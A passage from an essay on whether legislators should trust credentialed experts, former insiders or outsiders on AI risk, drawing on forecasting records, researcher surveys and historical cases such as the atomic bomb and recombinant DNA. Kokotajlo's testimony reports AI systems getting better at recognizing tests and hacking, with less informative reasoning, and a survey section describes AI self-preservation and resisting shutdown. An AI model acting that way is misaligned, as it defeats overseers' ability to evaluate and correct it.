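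Anthropic's proposals only partly fit Cruz's theory. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a high threshold would be an odd way to keep out small competitors, whose models are less likely to reach it. It would suit a company that wants to be seen asking for regulation that would rarely restrict it.

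On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic might want to slow down because they were spending investors' money so fast. If Wimbish and Dayen are right, a company could sincerely want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. Its support would then be weaker evidence of danger, though the slowdown could still be a good idea.

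Scott also asked why anyone with a family would build something that might kill them. Many people at AI companies would answer that others will build it anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead the work. That answer is coherent but convenient for people with valuable shares. Because Coxon had resigned, he didn't have to give it.

The senior Democrat who told Solender that extreme predictions damage a speaker's credibility said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Giving up shares does not answer this objection, which concerns the prediction rather than the speaker's motive. Cruz, by contrast, distrusted the companies but still negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so a legislator can apparently work on a danger without trusting the people who warn about it.

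### A former insider before the Senate

On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. He had left a doctorate in philosophy to research the future of AI, according to his profile on the forum LessWrong. He therefore had no advanced degree in computer science or any other technical field. The other witnesses included Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Chris Painter of METR.

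Kokotajlo (2026) opened *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* by telling the senators that part of his job at OpenAI had been to forecast AI's future, and that he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He did not mention his education. Without his time at OpenAI he would count as an outsider, so his case is good evidence that a former job can substitute for a degree in getting someone a hearing. But his published forecasts had also made him well known, and may have mattered as much to the subcommittee as the job did.

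Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. People would then oversee thousands of AIs doing research, as a board of directors oversees a company, and would depend on the AIs' explanations of what was going on. He argued that mistakes would also become harder to detect, because AI systems are getting better at recognizing tests and at hacking, and their written reasoning is becoming less informative.

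He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so he quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher there, on what happens inside the company now. Selsam had written that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Even former insiders have to rely on the credibility of current ones once their own knowledge is out of date.

Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency, and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also asked companies to use less of their computing power for AI research and development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10%.

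He also proposed a way to check whether companies that promise to slow down are sincere. If they are, measures of their progress towards automated research should rise more slowly. This is a better test than asking about motives, because a company that only wants to hamper its competitors would continue its own research at full speed. The test would not address Wimbish and Dayen's argument, since a company that slowed down to save money would also pass. It also requires honest internal measurements from the companies, which is partly why he wanted transparency first.

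### Standing that an employer can take away

Kokotajlo told the senators that he had resigned partly to speak more freely. An employee who speaks out without leaving risks her job, and her employer can dispute her reasons for speaking.

Suppose an AI company fires a safety researcher for what she told an outside evaluator. The company says she broke its rules on sensitive information, and she says it is punishing her for raising a safety problem.

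Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about sensitive information while trying to tell an outside evaluator something important, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy it. A legislator who heard both accounts would struggle to choose between them, because the company would hold most of the evidence. Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators continuing access to their companies. That access would let evaluators see for themselves some of what employees now take a risk to tell them. But the promise is voluntary, and Carson doubts that oversight should depend on such commitments.

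An AI company cannot take away the professorship or doctorate of an academic who criticises it. But it can fire an employee who speaks out, cut off their access to the information that made them worth hearing, and tell the public that they left because of misconduct. Former employees such as Kokotajlo keep some credibility, but their knowledge of the company becomes more outdated each month.

Insiders' warnings are often vague, perhaps because employees who provide evidence may be breaking their company's rules on confidential information. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails and specific examples from Coxon. Coxon had revealed nothing confidential, so Anthropic had little to accuse him of, but journalists also had little they could check.

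## Whether credentialed experts have been more right about AI

Journalists could check little of what Coxon wrote, but many experts have made claims about AI that anyone can check. If credentials are a good filter, people who hold them should have judged AI better than others. Whether they have depends on what they were judging. People can score a forecast of what AI will be able to do by a given date once that date passes. Researchers can also ask experts how much they know about work on AI safety. But nobody can yet score an estimate of the chance of extinction.

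### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. On AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

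| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong. If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of language models explains all four results, so they are closer to one test than to four. On any single question, the result was only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

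The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate only on AI. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their subject rather than knowledge of it. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group was less accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

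A more recent scoring covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a company head says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen. He is a writer on AI who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and he includes his own forecasts:

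| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
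| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the most embarrassing for people with credentials. It is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example, and less than two years later OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof. VentureBeat reported that the answer in a similar 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. The researchers' median date had moved slightly later while the systems were getting better.

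Some experts predicted faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's progress than most, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, helps to explain the caution. During the "AI winters", the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised more than they could deliver, so academics learned to emphasise rigorous results and avoid predictions. In 2024, a professor who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem within two years would have risked looking foolish to the colleagues who review her papers, but she would have risked almost nothing by predicting 2054. If so, the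 process that gives researchers their credentials may also have made their forecasts too slow.

People at AI companies have been surprised too. Stephanie Chan is one of 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. She wrote that the pace had surprised her "again and again", no matter how often she updated her predictions. Someone who adjusted fully after each surprise would find progress slower than they predicted about as often as faster.

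These comparisons favour AI experts only modestly. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate while progress is rapid, but might not in the next period. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Company heads know about systems the public has not seen and can decide when to release them, so their accuracy is a better reason to listen to people in institutional positions than to people with doctorates. Neither scoring compares professors with self-taught people who have studied AI for years. The "public" in these studies means people with no particular knowledge of AI.

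### Two professors and an outsider

A well-chosen prediction can easily make a professor or an amateur look good. One safeguard is to use lists that someone else has compiled and include every named person on them with a settled prediction. Two such lists are Todd's article and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent claims about AI. Together they include two professors, Hinton and Gary Marcus, and one outsider, Todd himself.

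Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon make them obsolete. The ledger set the deadline at 2021 and marks the prediction as a miss. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd scores five of his own formal forecasts, of which three were within the range he had given and two were much too low. His record looks better than the professors', but he scored it himself and gave ranges, which are easier to get right than a single date.

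The ledger also marks predictions by three company heads as misses. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code. Todd judges company heads much less harshly because he considers how late a prediction came true, while the ledger counts one that comes true a year late as a failure. Todd's method is more useful to a legislator deciding whether to prepare for something, since a year's delay would rarely change her decision. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

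Todd's list includes the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd puts overall progress at 70 to 90%. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo is a professor, but Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, so this only partly counts as a success for outsiders.

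Yudkowsky is on neither list, but he made one forecast that can be compared directly with an expert's. In a public exchange with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with a doctorate in computer science, he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave about 8%, close to the 8.6% from the experts in the 2022 tournament. They recorded these numbers years before the result, so nobody picked the question afterwards. But Yudkowsky also thought the gold medal unlikely, and giving it about twice Christiano's probability on one question is weak evidence that he forecasts better.

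Hinton was more reliable on how neural networks work than on the future of radiology. In a 2018 lecture he said it was much better to build a language system with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" and let it acquire that knowledge itself. Robert Wright points out in a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026) that today's language models learn this way. To predict what would happen to radiologists, Hinton also needed to know about hospitals, patients and medical regulation.

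### What AI researchers know about safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had published AI research or worked or studied in the field. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and roughly 10% replied. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and participants in a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

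One question was about instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. The idea is central to the argument that a superintelligent system would be dangerous, yet 63% of the respondents, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of it or knew only the name. The overall figure was 58% for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

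These results support Yampolskiy's complaint that most AI researchers are experts in something else. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and the results measure vocabulary more than understanding. Though most respondents didn't know the term, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers were in turn less familiar than the others with some of the harder concepts in machine learning.

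Campaigners like to cite another result, that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Since those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can take a danger seriously and still think other people exaggerate it.

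People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field thinks some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It also doesn't show whether people become worried because they read about safety or read about safety because they are already worried.

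A third possibility is that the correlation comes from the respondents who work on safety, fewer than a dozen people who know the terms and worry a great deal. Field's group averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between working on safety and calling the risks overstated. If working on safety also had a correlation of 0.55 with knowing the term, which is plausible, multiplying the two gives −0.22. In that case, the survey would have produced nearly the same result even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else.

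Field did run one test of cause and effect, in which respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents' views hardly changed, and chance could explain the small shift towards concern. This counts against the idea that experts would worry if someone explained the argument to them. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so the test could easily have missed the effect of learning the subject properly.

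### Estimates of extinction risk

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers on human extinction. It emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kestin and Soares note that on one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the median estimate was 5% and the average 16.2%. The average is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Newspapers mostly reported the 5%, but a campaigner could honestly quote the 16.2%.

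Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who led the survey replied that people had underestimated its methods because of misunderstandings. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, includes checks on whether participants differed from the 85% of invitees who did not reply.

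A bigger problem is that the answers depended heavily on the wording. Researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the median was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so people with settled views should not have given dates 69 years apart. Their estimates of extinction risk are probably no more considered.

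Estimates also vary with who is asked. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled several groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave an average 24% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. The 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 8%. The Harvard audience for Soares's talk, whose average was 50.5% before he began, differed in a similar way from the researchers in the 2023 survey. Both the conference-goers and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The researchers on the list had not, but they had spent their careers building AI and may have had their own reasons to think well of it.

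More recent work deals less with probabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though a researcher can favour that without thinking extinction likely.

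Most legislators will never see these surveys and will know only the most famous scientists. Tech Brew (2025) quotes researchers who ran another survey of the field and who complain that a few "powerful people" drown out its range of views. But even the famous scientists disagree. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton has at times put the risk from AI at 50% or more, and Bengio also considers it serious. LeCun wrote in 2023 that it was below 1%.

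Twenty years without a catastrophe would do little to settle their disagreement. Someone who had put the risk at 1% would have given that outcome a probability of 0.99, and someone who had said 10% would have given it 0.90. The ratio is only 1.1, so a legislator should barely change her opinion of which of them is the better judge. Even if the higher estimate had been 50%, the ratio would be only about two. She would learn more by asking each of them to forecast smaller events that are likely on one view and unlikely on the other.

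### When experience makes people accurate

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for doubting expert intuition, and Gary Klein, known for admiring it, wrote a paper together in 2009 and found that they mostly agreed about when to trust it. An expert's intuition is reliable if the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions. People who pick shares or predict politics years ahead usually do not, though they may feel just as confident.

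Political forecasters are the best-studied example. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did no better than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue, and the more famous ones tended to do worse.

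AI researchers who train models find out within days or weeks whether a change helped, so their judgement about training methods is probably good. Forecasts of test scores a year or two ahead are an intermediate case. Todd says he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, though on the curve that progress was following it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. But he had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he could not have learned this from years of experience with the older trend.

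Forecasts of AGI meet neither condition. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. They were older than the average academic, so few will have the chance to learn from the result. The methods have also changed. When the same poll asked respondents to pick any number of approaches that would contribute most to human-level AI, 48% chose cognitive science and only 40% chose artificial neural networks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a tendency for forecasters to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of past predictions.

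Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against outcomes, so a legislator who wants to judge forecasters by their track records instead of their credentials has to look at their accuracy on smaller questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its 2022 participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found almost no correlation. So track records in this case give little reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

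AI systems may soon make track records easier to obtain. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A legislator could use one to check an expert's claim about next year's AI models. But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how this accuracy declines on less conventional questions, and questions about human extinction are among the least conventional.

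The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030. The answers may show whether accuracy over eight years predicts people's views on long-term risk better than accuracy over three does. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

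## Four earlier cases of expert influence on technology policy

Governments had to decide which experts to trust long before anyone asked them to act on AI. The older disputes are useful evidence because historians know how they ended and can compare what people asked for with what officials did. Sometimes they can also read the officials' own explanations. The people who tried to change policy on the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA, AIDS drugs and nanotechnology ranged from Nobel laureates to patients with no scientific training.

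### The bomb in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realized in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and could lead to a bomb. He had a doctorate from Berlin but little standing among nuclear physicists. By the summer of 1939 other scientists had split the uranium atom, and Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* reports that he had come to Columbia University on a three-month guest appointment, paid for his experiments with borrowed money, and needed about $35,000 of graphite and uranium for the next stage. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the Army and Navy refused.

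Szilard turned to Albert Einstein, an old friend with whom he had once designed refrigerators. Belgium's colony in the Congo mined uranium, and Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so at first Szilard only wanted him to warn Belgium. According to Schäfer, in *Long Island*, Einstein had not thought of a chain reaction until Szilard explained it to him that day. The most famous scientist in the world was therefore supporting an argument he had just heard. By Goldman's reasoning, his support was not an independent judgement, though unlike the president he could follow the physics.

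Even with Einstein's signature, the letter reached Franklin Roosevelt only through Alexander Sachs, an economist and banker who was a friend of the president. Sachs gave Roosevelt his own summary of the letter on 11 October, and later said that "no scientist could sell it to him", according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* blames Roosevelt for taking two months to see Sachs after receiving the letter. But Schäfer finds that Sachs was still "sitting" on it in early October, so the president probably had not received it by then.

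Szilard had the idea, Einstein the reputation and Sachs the access to Roosevelt. Roosevelt was convinced enough to reply, telling Einstein that he had set up a board to investigate uranium (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). The government gave the physicists $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). ControlAI's staff also borrowed authority when they opened briefings with Hinton's name, but unlike Szilard, they could get their own meetings.

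Historians disagree about how much the letter achieved. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that it was vital and says it led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Schäfer thinks little would have changed without it. The new committee wrote a report that stayed on file well into 1940. Work sped up only after Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed a large research institution in Washington, proposed a national committee for defence research. In June 1940, as France was falling, Roosevelt approved the proposal in less than ten minutes, and Bush's committee took over the uranium work.

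In July 1941 Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the draft's influence partly to the "high credibility" the British scientists had with Bush and Roosevelt. Their case was also much more specific than the one in Einstein's letter, so nobody can say whether the case or their standing mattered more.

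The timing supports Schäfer's view, because the full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after the letter. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard in which Katja Grace similarly found that the committee Roosevelt created does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Szilard complained to Bush in 1942 that the government had wasted its opportunity. Bush wrote years later that he did not know whether the letter had stirred Roosevelt's interest. The letter reached Roosevelt, was believed and led to a small committee, but it probably had little influence on the decision to build the bomb.

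### The bomb in 1945

By 1945 Szilard had a much stronger position, as chief physicist at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. With Germany nearly beaten, he now wanted to prevent an arms race. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt for him again, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk (Byers 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*). Szilard then met James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought the American bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable".

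Niels Bohr, one of the century's great physicists, had gained more access to leaders but got a worse result. In 1944 he met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and argued for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb. Churchill was hostile, while Roosevelt seemed sympathetic. The next month, the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance (Langosco 2022, *Linkpost*).

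In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory made a more formal attempt. Their chairman, James Franck, had a Nobel prize, and the members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an international agreement required. Without an agreement, they thought, other nations might overcome America's head start in three or four years. Their forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but it did not help them win the argument.

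Franck took the report to Washington, where officials told him, falsely, that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was away. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is unclear whether Stimson ever saw the report. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, attached a memo that Byers thinks he meant to weaken the report's effect. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible.

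The committee also had its own Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. All of them except Oppenheimer had Nobel prizes. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

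An official could not have used credentials to choose between these two groups, just as a legislator cannot use the Turing Award to choose between Hinton and LeCun. The groups differed in official standing, because the government had appointed the panel and asked for its opinion. Neither group claimed to be expert on the policy question. Franck and colleagues wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, and Compton and colleagues disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems. The officials took the panel's advice anyway, perhaps because it agreed with their earlier decision.

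Szilard tried once more with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Seventy people signed the version of 17 July, 20 of them junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and had long disliked Szilard, did not pass the petition to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

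We therefore cannot tell from the petition whether 70 scientists would have persuaded Truman, but it does show that employees depend on their superiors to pass a warning on. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. He concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, found that Army censors cut purely political passages from the Franck Report before its public release in 1946. The cuts included a warning that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

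Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, whose study Langosco summarises, conclude that only the person who makes decisions can reliably affect them. That seems too strong, since Bush got most of what he wanted without having Roosevelt's job. A reader who replied to Langosco thought Szilard and Bohr failed because their task was very hard and the military had no reason to treat physicists as authorities on how to use a weapon.

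Szilard had more standing in 1945 than in 1939 but achieved less, and the difference in what he asked for probably explains this better than his standing does. In 1939 he asked for a few thousand dollars to explore something a government near a world war would want. In 1945 he asked the same government to hold back a weapon it had spent years building and hoped would end the war.

### Biologists who regulated themselves

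Szilard had also tried to slow the science itself. In 1939 he persuaded several physicists to withhold results that might help Germany, but the effort largely collapsed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing. Biologists managed to slow their own research in 1974. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, and some worried that they might create a new disease. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks.

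In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. The organisers had excellent credentials, with posts at Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard, Britain's Medical Research Council and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The meeting agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

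They described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. For riskier work they also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. The participants at the meeting wanted some experiments to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of culture that could make a harmful product.

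Berg and colleagues called their estimates of risk provisional and said that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory. They wanted help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology. Yampolskiy makes the same complaint about AI researchers, but Berg and colleagues made it about themselves, as developers of the technology.

The NIH modeled the rules it issued in June 1976 on Asilomar's guidelines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. This is a much clearer case of influence than Einstein's letter, because the scientists proposed a particular policy and the agency adopted much of it within sixteen months.

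Credentials were only part of the reason. The NIH paid for much of the research, so it could attach conditions to its grants without waiting for Congress. It also helped fund the conference, and one of the five organisers, Maxine Singer, worked there. The biologists were asking for rules that would let them resume work, and they had reason to fear that politicians would write stricter ones if they did nothing. No powerful group stood to lose much. A pause in AI development would cost companies and their investors a great deal, which may be one reason Bengio and Russell made no progress in the Senate with their call for one.

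### Cambridge asks its citizens

In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded public hearings at which scientists spoke on both sides. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month moratorium on work at the two highest NIH containment levels, P3 and P4, and for a board to study the matter.

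The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. Some people wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists, but he refused. In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), he wrote that the issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views on the subject". He also worried about letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens too, because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

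He appointed residents instead. The eight people he named in his letter included a former mayor who ran a business, a nun, a structural engineer and a community volunteer. Some had relevant credentials. Two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases, and another was a public health nurse. But Sullivan described none of the eight as a recombinant DNA researcher.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council voted nine to none on 7 February 1977 to make nearly all of the board's recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required weakened bacteria for every P3 experiment and tests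 for resistance to common antibiotics. Laboratories had to try to find out whether the organisms were surviving in their workers' intestines. The city banned the most hazardous experiments, set up a permanent committee to inspect laboratories, and could fine laboratories that broke the rules $200 a day or close them.

This is good evidence for the view that policymakers can judge arguments. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board impressed them. When experts on opposite sides both say that a group of novices understood the subject, they provide the appraisal by qualified judges that Goldman recommends.

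The board ended up close to the NIH's position, so the city would arguably have lost little by adopting the federal rules. The extra conditions suggest that the members did more than defer, but nobody knows whether those conditions made anyone safer. The time the members spent is a bigger obstacle to copying them. A legislator who gives a campaigner 45 minutes would need more than 130 such meetings to match their 100 hours, and the members, unlike a legislator, had only one subject to study.

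### Patients who learned the science

In early 1987 the United States approved its first drug against HIV, AZT. Most people with AIDS could get any other treatment only by joining a clinical trial. Trials commonly gave some participants a placebo and excluded people who took other medicines, even ones that could prevent deadly infections. The protest group ACT UP formed in New York that March. Few of its members had scientific degrees, but within about three years some were helping to run the government's trials.

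The sociologist Steven Epstein told their story in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) and in his book *Impure Science* (1996). He asked how people without credentials had made scientists believe them, and found four methods:

- They learned the language of medicine. Mark Harrington, who had no scientific training, started by making a glossary of the words he did not know. Iris Long, a chemist who had worked on drugs, taught other members how trials and the agencies that oversaw them worked.
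- They established themselves as the representatives of people with HIV. Researchers could not run trials without volunteers who would enrol and follow the rules, so they had a practical reason to listen.
- They combined moral arguments with scientific ones. Desperate patients were breaking the rules by taking other drugs secretly, or by sharing pills so that everyone got some of the real medicine. Activists argued that a more humane trial would therefore also produce more reliable results.
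- They took sides in disputes that scientists were already having. Some researchers wanted trials with very similar patients under strict conditions, while others preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. The activists supported the second group and gained allies with credentials.

Epstein describes how Susan Ellenberg, a government statistician, read ACT UP's plan for AIDS research at a conference in Montreal in 1989 and found much of it sensible. She and her colleagues began inviting activists to their discussions. The activists' interactional expertise was more useful because some statisticians already doubted the usual methods.

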